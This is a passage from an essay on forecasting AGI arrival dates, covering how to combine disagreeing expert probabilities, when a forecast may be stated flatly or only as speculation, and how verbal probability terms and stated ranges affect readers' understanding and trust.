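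The middle of the range depends on what she measures, so taking it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings of some capability away, and each doubling takes between four and eight months. The midpoint is six months per doubling, so ten take 60 months. But the same range is 1.5 to 3 doublings a year. The midpoint of that is 2.25 a year, so ten take about 53 months.

The researcher could also keep her two experts' forecasts as a set instead of averaging them. Here are the three claims again.

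| Claim | Average | Attitude to the average | Set | What both forecasts support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2040 | 0.725 | Speculate that it is true | 0.55 to 0.90 | More likely than not |
| By end of 2032 | 0.50 | Suspend judgment | 0.25 to 0.75 | Neither side |
| Not by end of 2028 | 0.70 | Speculate that it is true | 0.50 to 0.90 | At least as likely as not |

The two methods give nearly the same result, but they respond differently to new evidence. Suppose she learns something that is 1.1 times as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2032 as if it won't. Her average rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and even this weak evidence is enough that, by Goldberg's definition, she may now speculate that it will arrive by then. The set moves only to between 0.27 and 0.77, so she goes on suspending judgment, which seems more sensible. She still responds to evidence, since a ratio of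 three to one would move the set to between 0.50 and 0.90.

Ranges are also arbitrary, since it is hard to say why one should run from 0.25 to 0.75 and not from 0.20 to 0.80. DiGiovanni concedes that exact endpoints misrepresent vague beliefs, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single probability.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a betting argument to conclude that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. An invented pair of bets shows how a range can cause trouble. One pays a researcher $15 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2032 and costs her $10 if it doesn't. The other pays $15 if it doesn't arrive and costs $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees her $5. If her probability that the milestone arrives by then ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, she may decline each bet when it is offered separately, because each has an expected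 loss at one end of the range, and so miss the certain $5. With any single probability she would accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable above 0.4 and the second below 0.6.

DiGiovanni answers that a person with indeterminate beliefs can still avoid choices that leave her worse off whatever happens. Here she could do so by considering the two bets together, which takes some foresight, but inventing a digit would be worse. For calculations that need one number, the researcher can use 0.50 for 2032, as long as she remembers that it is the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.75 and doesn't conclude that she knows the odds are even.

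## When to assert a forecast and when to offer it as speculation

A flat statement gives listeners something to rely on and makes the speaker responsible for it. If the official reorganises his department because the researcher told him that AGI will arrive by 2030, he can fairly ask her later how she knew. If she had only speculated, he would have less to complain about. What she may say about a date therefore depends on who is listening as well as on what she believes about it.

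In this section, AGI means AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, as in the two-expert example, and "by 2030" means by the end of 2030. If we spread each expert's probability for 2029–2032 evenly across those years, Expert A gives AGI by 2030 a probability of about 0.63 and Expert B about 0.18. The researcher has adopted their average, 0.40.

### What a flat statement requires

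The best-known rule for assertion, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that you should assert something only if you know it. Much of the evidence for it comes from how people talk. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, point out that "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds contradictory, although both halves could be true. Adding "I think" to the first half removes the oddity. It is also odd to say "Jane left, I believe, and I know she did", because someone who knows doesn't need "I believe". Both patterns make sense if a statement without a hedge presents the speaker as knowing it.

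A high probability isn't enough for knowledge. If a man flatly tells a friend before a lottery draw that her ticket won't win, he is claiming more than he knows, even when the odds against her are a million to one.

Jennifer Lackey's rule is less strict. A speaker doesn't have to believe a claim to assert it, but it must be reasonable for her to believe it, and she must assert it for that reason. For example, a forecaster might be unable to stop feeling that AGI is a century away, even though she sees that the evidence points to an earlier date. Under Lackey's rule, she may assert what the evidence supports.

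Asserting "AGI will arrive by 2030" breaks both rules. The researcher's probability of 0.40 is far too low, and A's 0.63 is also too low. Even 0.95 wouldn't be enough for A if Goldberg is right that systematic disagreement takes away the justification for belief. Some claims about the future can still be asserted flatly. Anyone can say that the United States will hold a presidential election in 2028, because no informed person disputes it.

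Goldberg saw that his scepticism threatens ordinary debate among philosophers. If assertion requires justified belief, and nobody has justified beliefs about contested claims, then everyone who advances such a claim lacks warrant. And if reasonable people don't believe contested claims, a reasonable person who advances one doesn't believe what she is saying, which looks insincere. A and B could hardly open a debate about dates without one fault or the other. Goldberg keeps his scepticism but rejects both conclusions by giving up the assumption that assertion always requires belief.

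### How the purpose of a conversation sets the standard

Goldberg builds on Paul Grice, who treated conversation as cooperative and held that people should contribute what its accepted purpose requires. Grice told speakers not to say anything they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Goldberg adds that the purpose of the conversation determines how much evidence is adequate. If you need directions and someone tells you where the Empire State Building is, you expect him to know. You expect a logician who announces a theorem to have something close to a proof, but you don't expect that of a philosopher who defends a claim in ethics.

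This works only if the people talking all understand the purpose of the conversation, believe the others are taking it into account, and believe the others expect the same of them. For example, philosophers debating an old dispute all know that it is unresolved and want to keep arguing anyway. They therefore expect a speaker to have reasons for her claim and answers to objections, and her claim is warranted if she has them. She is sincere if she thinks the view is defensible and is committed to defending it, but not if she privately thinks it is hopeless.

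Goldberg mostly assumes that people who defend a contested view think it better supported than its denial. By that standard, A could sincerely defend 2030, but the researcher, at 0.40, could not. In a footnote, Goldberg doubts this requirement. He suggests that a person might reasonably defend a view she thinks unlikely, though it would be slightly perverse if she didn't expect the evidence to favour it in the end. The looser standard seems right for a seminar, for the same reason that Holly may study the less popular drug.

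Goldberg thinks the standard for assertion returns to knowledge when speaker and hearer share little background. A speaker who can't tell what her hearers need, or what they will do with her answer, has to give one that is good enough for even the most demanding of them.

Benton and van Elswyk raise a good objection to Goldberg's rule. Suppose a speaker says, "Jane left the party, I think," in a setting that calls for knowledge. If that is an assertion, the speaker has broken the rule, because she lacks the required knowledge. But she has done nothing wrong, since she made clear to her listeners that she only thinks Jane left. Goldberg suggested to them that such a remark might be an assertion by courtesy, from someone who wants to help but can't meet the standard. They answer that announcing that you are breaking a rule doesn't excuse you from it. One solution is to treat hedged statements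 as a different kind of act, such as conjecturing or guessing, with a lower standard of its own.

The objection is a problem for Goldberg's theory of assertion, but it hardly affects the researcher. On either approach, she shouldn't give strangers a date without qualification. In the seminar, Goldberg would allow her to say "AGI will arrive by 2030", but Williamson wouldn't. She can satisfy both by starting with "I'll defend the view that".

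### The same forecast in a seminar, a hearing and a newspaper

Suppose Expert A says "AGI will arrive by 2030" at a research seminar. The other researchers have read the same papers and know that Expert B will speak next. They take the sentence as an invitation to object, and A can answer their objections, so the claim is warranted and sincere by Goldberg's standard. But a visitor from a ministry who has come to learn what the experts think may not share that understanding and may write down "2030" as a finding, as may anyone who watches the recording.

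Legislators call A to a hearing because they need information to decide whether to spend money or pass a law. In Goldberg's account, when a hearer faces a practical task and is relying on the speaker, evidence for a claim is adequate if it makes it reasonable to act as though the claim were true. It would not be reasonable to act as though AGI were certain to arrive by 2030 on the basis of A's probability of 0.63, let alone an average of 0.40.

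A has to replace the claim with one the members at the hearing can use. Telling them that experts disagree and that the claim is one side's case would correct their view of the evidence to match the seminar's, but their task would be the same, and they still couldn't plan on the date.

In a newspaper interview, there is almost no shared understanding. Some readers know the debate well, while others have never heard of AGI. One may be choosing a degree and another deciding whether to keep paying into a pension. A can't know which of them will act on the forecast, so the standard for asserting it is knowledge, which A doesn't have. Even if the reporter understands that A is arguing a case, readers may not, because they weren't part of that conversation.

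### What a hedge changes

A could tell the reporter, "AGI will arrive by 2030, I think." People hedge like this as often as every fifteen seconds in some settings where researchers have counted. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a bare statement signals that the speaker knows, and words like "I think", "probably" or "possibly" cancel that signal and put a weaker position in its place. Speakers must actually be in the position they signal.

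A listener is entitled to believe a forecast at most as strongly as the speaker expressed it. "Probably" may justify a credence above one half, but not a settled belief. If the listener repeats the forecast and someone challenges it, the speaker has to defend it only at the strength originally expressed. So if a forecaster says "by 2030, I think" and a headline drops "I think", the newspaper is to blame for the added certainty. But that doesn't help a reader who saw only the headline, and the forecaster could have foreseen the omission.

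Speakers can also mislead by hedging too much. Under van Elswyk's rule, a person who knows something may still say "I think", and people do this to escape challenges, protect their reputations or avoid a quarrel. But they could have entitled the hearer to a stronger attitude toward the claim. For example, an employee of an AI company might have seen clear internal evidence that research has sped up, but tell a legislator only that this is "possible". That statement is true, but it gives the legislator no more reason to act than he had before.

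Simion proposes a stricter rule, that a speaker may conjecture something only if she knows she has some warrant for it but not sufficient warrant. The employee would break this rule because they have too much evidence. Someone who named 2030 because it is a round number would also break it, since they have no evidence.

Forecasters might say they are predicting, not asserting. When a football fan says "We'll win on Saturday", nobody asks how she knows. Benton and Turri (2013), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, connect predicting to the standards for properly expecting something, which are weaker than those for knowing it. A might meet that standard for 2030, but the researcher doesn't, since at 0.40 she doesn't expect AGI by then. Cariani argues that some predictions are also assertions and others aren't, and the defence works only if listeners can tell which kind they are hearing.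 Listeners understand that the fan is only predicting, but an expert witness who says "AGI will arrive by 2030" sounds much like one who says that a bridge will fail under a given load.

### Whether "40% by 2030" avoids the problem

The obvious remedy is to give a probability. If the researcher says "40% by 2030", she seems to have allowed for the disagreement already.

Whether a word like "probably" weakens a statement depends on the question the statement answers. Benton and van Elswyk compare two conversations that both contain the sentence "Jane probably left the party." If someone has asked who left, "probably" hedges the claim that Jane did. If someone has asked who *probably* left, the sentence is an unhedged claim about a probability. Percentages work the same way. If the official asks whether AGI will arrive by 2030 and the researcher says "Probably not", she has hedged. If he asks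 how likely it is and she says "40%", she has made a flat statement about a probability, and he may fairly ask how she knows it is 40%.

What she would need to know depends on what "40%" means. If it describes only her own state of mind, she knows it well enough, but the official didn't ask about that. If it describes what the evidence supports, A and B dispute it just as they dispute the date, and the average contradicts both.

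Sarah Moss, whose work van Elswyk draws on, holds instead that speakers can assert a probability directly, and that in doing so they instruct the hearer how confident to be. She also thinks that a credence, even one of 0.4, can amount to knowledge. If so, someone who says that a card from a well-shuffled pack has a 25% chance of being a heart could satisfy even Williamson's rule. That figure is right because a quarter of the cards are hearts, but nothing comparable makes 0.40 the right number for AGI. As long as equally competent people give such different figures, it is hard to see how any of their credences could amount to knowledge. A researcher who switches from a date to a percentage is therefore still making a disputed claim.

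It is usually a better one to make, though, because a decision may not depend on the disputed part. Suppose the official will draw up a contingency plan if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 10%. A's figure, B's figure and the average are all above 10%, so he would do the same whichever he used. Both experts accept that the chance is above 10%, and the evidence for that claim is adequate for his task. The researcher should check it against other peers too, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who gives only about 20% by 2039, could easily be below 10% for 2030.

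The researcher can also assert facts about the disagreement itself. She knows that one expert's distribution implies about 63%, the other's implies about 18%, and the average is 40%. Toby Ord has suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A speaker can know this is true while the date remains in dispute, because it describes what forecasters believe. But the institute's median expert expects a later date, so anyone who uses Ord's sentence should be ready to say whom "leading" includes.

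### Publishing a conclusion you don't believe

Scientists often publish unqualified conclusions that other scientists dispute. The philosophers Dang and Bright argue that such conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by the scientists who publish them.

Dang and Bright's main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912 Bragg argued in a series of articles that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of particles. He knew that his rival Charles Barkla had experimental evidence against this, and in 1910 he admitted in a private letter that the neutral pair was only the best model available and that he had no right to claim more. In 1912 an experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals showed that they were waves, not the particles Bragg had proposed.

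Dang and Bright think Bragg was right to publish his theory before he believed it. His articles provoked other physicists to investigate and led to an informative dispute with Barkla, which would not have happened if Bragg had waited. The two men had produced their X-rays differently, and by comparing their conflicting results, physicists learned that the method of production affects the energy of the rays.

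Dang and Bright also argue that any science that divides its labour among rival approaches will produce conflicting conclusions, which can't all be true. And a scientist who knows how often new findings fail may be unable to believe that hers is an exception. A rule that required scientists to believe their conclusions would keep her from publishing but let a more arrogant colleague publish. They suggest instead that a conclusion is fit to publish if it would be justified by the data from a properly conducted study together with the earlier work that the field expects its members to consult.

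By this standard, a forecaster could extrapolate METR's time horizons, arrive at 2029 and publish that date as her conclusion, even if other evidence makes her expect a later one. Her colleagues would learn what the trend implies and could look for the flaw in the extrapolation.

But Dang and Bright apply the standard only to what scientists tell other scientists. They exclude statements to the public and policymakers, such as the reports of the UN's climate panel. A layperson who read only specialist journals and took every conclusion as advice would think that scientists constantly say false things. AI forecasters can't rely on this separation because they mostly publish on open websites, where an official may read a post the same day a colleague does.

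The standard also assumes that a field has agreed on its methods and teaches them to newcomers. RAND's reviewers suspected that AGI forecasting lacks shared standards of evidence. If so, requiring work to be "properly conducted" rules out very little. A forecaster can partly compensate by stating the method and the conclusion in the same sentence, as in "if this trend continues, AGI will arrive in 2029".

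### What makes speculation responsible

If the researcher can't assert a date, she may still publish a speculation about it. Here "speculation" means an act, not the attitude that Goldberg describes. Schindler's *Speculation* reviews a book in which the philosopher Peter Achinstein defines speculating as introducing an assumption that you think is or might be true, without knowing that there is evidence for it.

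Whether a claim about 2030 is speculative depends on what counts as evidence. In the weak sense, evidence is anything that makes a claim more probable. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic raised the probability of early AGI, so people who know about the estimate aren't speculating. Achinstein prefers a stronger sense, which requires a better than even chance that a correct explanation connects the claim and the evidence. By that standard, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.40 is still speculating. Schindler objects that a philosopher's choice of threshold shouldn't decide the matter, and that the definition confuses speculation with ignorance. A columnist who has never heard of METR and writes that AI research has sped up would be speculating, even though METR's staff could write the same sentence without speculating.

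Achinstein describes three policies on speculating. The conservative policy, which Newton professed but didn't follow, is not to speculate. The moderate policy, which he associates with William Whewell and Karl Popper, is to speculate only if you then test the speculation. The liberal policy, which he associates with Paul Feyerabend, is to speculate as freely as you like.

The conservative policy would have barred anyone from publishing *AI 2027* or any other story about how AGI might arrive, while the liberal one would allow any story. The moderate policy looks sensible, and a scenario with dated events can be tested, but Achinstein objects that the policy doesn't specify when the tests have to happen. This matters a great deal for AI because events can test a story about 2027 within a couple of years, while a story about 2045 will go untested for almost two decades, during which people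 may act on it. Achinstein rejects all three policies and would judge a speculation by the aims and circumstances of the people who make and evaluate it. Schindler finds him "disappointingly unclear" about what standards this involves.

Adrian Currie used to define speculation by how far it goes beyond the evidence, but he now defines it by its function. He argues that readers should judge an ordinary hypothesis by its evidence and a speculative one by what it helps people do, such as open a new line of research, design an experiment, show that something is possible or connect separate bodies of knowledge. Evidence matters for only some of these functions.

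An AI scenario can be useful as speculation even if it is unlikely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each of which is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is only about 11%, so the scenario is a poor forecast. But it may still show that AI research could automate itself through steps that are each plausible. *AI 2027* can serve that purpose, and researchers can model its steps one at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute used its "rapid" scenario for 2030 to give panelists a fixed description to compare with reality, which works however unlikely the scenario is.

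Some people write scenarios to warn the public, a function Currie doesn't list. Evidence matters for a warning because readers are meant to act. A scenario can therefore demonstrate what is possible and still be a poor warning, so its writers should tell readers which they intend. Currie thinks complaints about speculation are often legitimate when someone has presented a hypothesis as though the evidence for it were the point.

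Dresow classifies speculation by its results as productive, idle or egregious, the last of which hinders research. An author can't easily predict those results, so Dresow proposes four requirements that anyone can check beforehand. A speculation shouldn't omit or misrepresent relevant facts, and it shouldn't reinforce ideas that lack evidence. It should also fit with well-established results and avoid unnecessary complications. Dresow thinks scientists can sometimes relax the last two requirements, at a risk, but never the first two.

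A scenario that relies on METR's time horizons should mention that they come mainly from tasks whose results are easy to check. It also shouldn't depend on images of hostile machines familiar from films, because they will make the story feel plausible for reasons unrelated to evidence. A scenario in which automated research changes the economy within a year conflicts with the history of electrification, but an author may take that kind of risk if the story gives researchers something to investigate.

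Dresow's example of an unsuccessful risk is a paleontologist's proposal that a giant squid-like animal had arranged ichthyosaur bones into a self-portrait. Other paleontologists could do little with the idea except look for the animal's remains. An AI scenario that depends on an unspecified breakthrough in 2029 is hardly better, because nobody can check anything until then.

### Speaking early or staying silent

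Scientists usually stay silent until their evidence passes some standard, such as a statistical test at the 5% level. Toby Ord thinks this norm is wrong for AI timelines, because the stakes are very high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" as a common mistake. An official who hears nothing from experts will probably plan as though AGI weren't coming, which is also a forecast, and one that neither A nor B would defend.

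The case for withholding speculation is that the public trusts scientists partly because they usually check before they speak. Conjectures about vaccine side effects, amplified by some doctors and journalists, have at times turned people against vaccination, and infections have come back. Forecasters also risk their credibility when they name a date. One of Ord's readers worried that once 2027 has passed, people will dismiss the forecasters as always wrong and miss the larger point. If the researcher's 0.40 is about right, an unqualified forecast of "by 2030" has a 60% chance of being wrong.

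These are strong reasons not to state forecasts flatly or present conjectures as findings, but Ord recommends neither. He wants experts to admit their uncertainty, which he thinks many audiences appreciate. A forecast of 40%, with its basis explained, doesn't become false when 2031 arrives without AGI, although some people will treat it as if it had. Silence is still better for someone who has nothing to add to what the official has already heard. For everyone else, Ord has the better argument, though he admits he doesn't yet know how best to present such a forecast to the public.

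## Choosing the words and numbers

The researcher has decided to tell the official her probabilities and explain where they came from. The official will probably remember one or two figures and a phrase, and repeat them to people who never spoke to her. So she has to choose which figures to take from her distribution, whether to turn them into words, and how much to say about the doubts about them.

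### Which dates to give

A single figure leaves out much of a timeline forecast. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for AI that matches top human experts, which Toby Ord reproduced for Forethought, peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. That forecast is now out of date. The AI Futures Project's November update puts the chance of a very similar milestone before 2028 at 35–65%, compared with somewhere between 10% and 27% in Kokotajlo's earlier distribution. But the earlier distribution is still a good example because it has the long right tail that most timelines share.

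Someone who heard only "2028" would be surprised to learn that Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance of the milestone coming later or never. The median is less misleading, but Ord thinks almost everyone would have understood "four years" as "between three and five years". Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would take less than one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord adds that most people treat a named year as a deadline and complain once it has passed.

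The 80% interval shows how uncertain the forecast is, but not how the probability is distributed within it. Half of Kokotajlo's probability fell by 2030, so the first few years of his interval, "2027 to after 2050", held as much of it as the next twenty or more. A reader who sees only the interval will naturally place the centre in the late 2030s.

An average date usually doesn't exist, so it can't be relied on as a compromise. The expected wait is the sum, over every future year, of the chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived. If "never" has a probability of 3%, each year adds at least 0.03 to the sum, so a thousand years add at least 30, and the total has no limit. The average can be infinite even for someone who is sure that the milestone will arrive eventually. Suppose the chance that we are still waiting is 50% after 10 years, 25% after 20, 12.5% after 40, and so on. Each doubling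 of the time then adds about three and a half years to the expected wait, so the total again has no limit. A forecaster can get a finite average by counting only arrivals before 2100, but then the answer depends on the cut-off.

Ord imagines a smart policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's curve and replies, "Oh, so you are saying you have no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years". I think it badly undersells the forecast. Ord reads the curve as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. Someone with no idea couldn't give those numbers, and an official in Washington could plan with them or add the first two to get a 63% chance of arrival by early 2033.

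The researcher should do the same for her own official. She can ask which deadlines matter to him, such as the end of a budget or the opening of a new agency, and give the probability of arrival by each. Three deadlines are usually enough to show that the forecast is lopsided.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* is a good working example. The blogger defines AGI as AI smart enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Each forecast comes with a basic argument, reasons the date might be earlier or later, and a note on whose forecasts the blogger mostly follows. The blogger also explains the probability left for after 2045, which partly reflects a residual worry about being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

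The same post separately forecasts how long AI will take to actually do half of those jobs once it *could* do 90% of them. The median is 10 years. The researcher should not add this to 2034 and report 2044 as the median date for the second event, because medians don't generally add. When two independent waits both have long right tails, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the medians. If the official cares about jobs, the researcher should forecast the date of the second event directly.

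### Words that mean different odds to different people

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering that his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 in favour, and the highest was 80 to 20.

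The board members had discussed the wording at length and thought they agreed, but the phrase hid a wider disagreement than the one between Expert A, who gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, and Expert B, who gives 25%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the meaning of such words. They first tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but found that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. So they started from the odds instead and settled on five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The lower levels were "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%. They kept "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

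Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well" because these let a writer suggest odds without having to defend any. That makes the phrase dangerous in a forecast of AGI, because an official who reads that AGI "may well" arrive by 2030 will supply his own odds, and no later event could show that the writer was wrong.

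Phrases about time cause the same problem. In a CIA survey, only 7% of respondents rejected "next few years" as unusable, but 19% took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. If a forecaster puts most of the probability between 2028 and 2032, reading the phrase as three years instead of five could change the probability by half.

People still disagree about what such phrases mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports on an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", although British officials define it as a 40–50% chance. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. People who choose to take a quiz about probability aren't typical, but they are probably more careful with such words than most readers.

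US intelligence analysts now have to use a standard list of probability terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the agencies, sets out seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The director approved these standards again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community website. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own list. Here is the average of the two experts' forecasts in all three vocabularies.

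| AGI by the end of | Average | Kent's chart | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2030 | 40% | Between "probably not" and "chances about even" | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 2032 | 50% | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | About as likely as not |
| 2040 | 72.5% | Probable | Likely | Likely |

An American intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not", and in Britain it would only just count as a "realistic possibility". An official who has worked with more than one of these groups can't tell whose definitions a researcher is using unless the researcher also gives the number.

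Even with the right list, the official loses information, because the IPCC's "very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10%. Suppose a $200 million precaution would prevent a loss of $10 billion. At a probability of 9%, the expected loss is $900 million and the precaution is well worth buying, but at 0.1% the expected loss is $10 million and it isn't. Both probabilities are "very unlikely", so the official can't decide without asking for the number the researcher started from.

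The poets have a point about precision. The researcher's 72.5% comes from two forecasts that differ by 35 percentage points, so the half point is meaningless. She can say "a little over 70%". Readers will probably take a round number as approximate, since more than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five. Rounding to 70% loses very little, but if she writes "likely" instead, the official could take it to mean anything from 55% to 80% by one list or from 66% to 100% by another.

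Intelligence agencies have some experience using numbers for questions as uncertain as this one. A review of the book *War and Chance* for the CIA describes a forecasting contest about world politics that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. The agency closed it after two years because people who shared certain traits, including some training in numerical probability, were winning so easily. Since they had other traits in common, the contest doesn't show that numbers alone made them better, but it counts against the idea that probabilities are pointless wherever the evidence is mostly judgment.

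### What the IPCC's rules would allow for an AI date

The word "likely" describes the odds of an event but doesn't show whether they are based on fifty years of measurements or on two people's hunches. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) therefore gave climate scientists two separate scales.

Besides the likelihood scale in the table, scientists use a confidence scale that runs from "very low" to "very high". They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and wider agreement justify higher confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. For example, a physicist can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

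The two experts put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 63% and 18%, so agreement is low. The evidence consists of trends in test scores, models with disputed inputs, and surveys whose answers change with the wording. RAND's reviewers gave specific dates a low rating. If the researcher calls that evidence limited, then under the guidance she may state only "limited evidence, low agreement", without a confidence level, let alone a likelihood. She should instead explain what the date depends on and which signs to watch.

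A more generous reader might call the evidence medium, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are at least partly independent. Then "low confidence" might be permissible. Under the guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and should explain why they are presenting them, which the researcher could easily do for AGI. She still couldn't ordinarily give a probability, because Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should normally have high or very high confidence in any probability they state.

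The rules also forbid describing her 50% for 2032 as "about as likely as not," because scientists should not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. Her figure is only the midpoint between two experts who disagree, which is much closer to a lack of knowledge than to a finding about the odds.

She could state as fact that forecasters' dates have moved earlier in recent years, because this is well documented and hardly disputed, and the guidance allows plain statements of fact where the evidence is overwhelming. The guidance also recommends judging a cause and its effect separately. For the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil, an IPCC-style assessment would separately rate the claim that AI will take over AI research by some date and the claim that this would lead to runaway progress.

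The official would therefore learn a good deal about the dispute from a strict assessment, but he would not get a probability for 2030. Leaving it out may be right for an international panel, because governments would treat the panel's probability as settled science. It is less helpful to an official who will draw up a contingency plan if the probability is above 10%. If the researcher doesn't give him one, he will have to make one up, and he knows less about AI than she does. She should use the IPCC's distinction between likelihood and evidence, but still give him a probability and say how weak the evidence for it is.

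ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule is useful because a reader could take "we have high confidence that AGI by 2030 is unlikely" to mean that AGI almost certainly won't come by 2030, when the writer means that good evidence supports a chance of, say, 30%. Giving the likelihood in one sentence and the confidence level in another prevents this. The IPCC has had trouble keeping its own confidence and likelihood scales apart. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes complaints that IPCC scientists applied the scheme inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

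### How readers understand the official words

Even a careful scale works only if readers know it. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of some 10,000 people understood the terms as the IPCC does. People tended to underestimate the high probabilities and overestimate the low ones. So when a scientist writes "very likely", meaning at least 90%, many readers will think of a probability closer to 50%.

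When people also saw the numbers, the share who understood rose to 40%. Adding numbers takes little space and clearly helped, but most people still misread the statement. One of the researchers thought that people's opinions affected how they interpreted what they read. Someone who already thinks AGI is science fiction may well read "likely" as "perhaps", whatever figure follows it.

In advice to the IPCC (2016), Budescu proposed always printing the numerical range beside the word, and letting scientists narrow the range when their evidence allowed. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "Likely (65%–75%)". He expected this to suit both readers who prefer words and readers who prefer numbers, and to keep its meaning better in translation. No panel requires the researcher to use a word, so she can give only the number. If she writes "40% by the end of 2030", the official has no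 adjective to misread. If his press office wants to add one, she can check its choice.

Numbers can be slanted too. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. "A 40% chance of AGI by 2030" sounds like a warning and "a 60% chance of no AGI by 2030" sounds reassuring, so the official should hear both at least once.

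### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts suspect that giving a range makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the number with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

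Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range, and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. Only the caveat lowered trust in the people who wrote the report. Across four such experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with about 0.55 for the caveat, and had practically no effect on trust in the source.

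The two conditions differed in more than format, since readers could see from the range how large the uncertainty was but had to guess from the caveat. Vagueness may therefore have done more damage than uncertainty. The lesson for researchers is the same either way. Although it is the easiest to write, a sentence such as "these forecasts are of course highly uncertain" is probably the worst way to express doubt.

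In the third experiment, readers saw a news story about a fall in unemployment. Giving the fall as 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, didn't significantly lower their trust in the number, even though the range was proportionally huge. Giving only "between 17,000 and 215,000" did lower it. So it is better to say "about 40%, with experts at 18% and 63%" than "between 18% and 63%". A bare range also makes it easier for readers to settle on whichever end suits them. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

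Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this on the live *BBC News* website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those shown the range thought the figure less certain than readers who saw a plain 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for Covid-19 figures, with over 10,000 participants. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

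Older studies were less encouraging. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, but dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%. In small focus groups about breast screening, women with less education found a range confusing and trusted the information less. People can react in opposite ways even when a study finds no effect on average, and the researcher may be speaking to someone from the sceptical minority.

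AI timelines differ from what these experiments tested. The readers were judging facts about the present, such as how many people were unemployed, and the uncertainty came mostly from measurement. AGI lies in the future, where people presumably expect less precision. More importantly, the researcher's spread comes from experts contradicting each other, which a reader can take as a sign that one of them is incompetent or biased. A sampling error gives him no such reason to blame anyone. The experiments give her good reason to put numbers on her doubts, but they don't show how much harm it does to report the disagreement. I'd report it anyway, because the official will hear from the other expert sooner or later.

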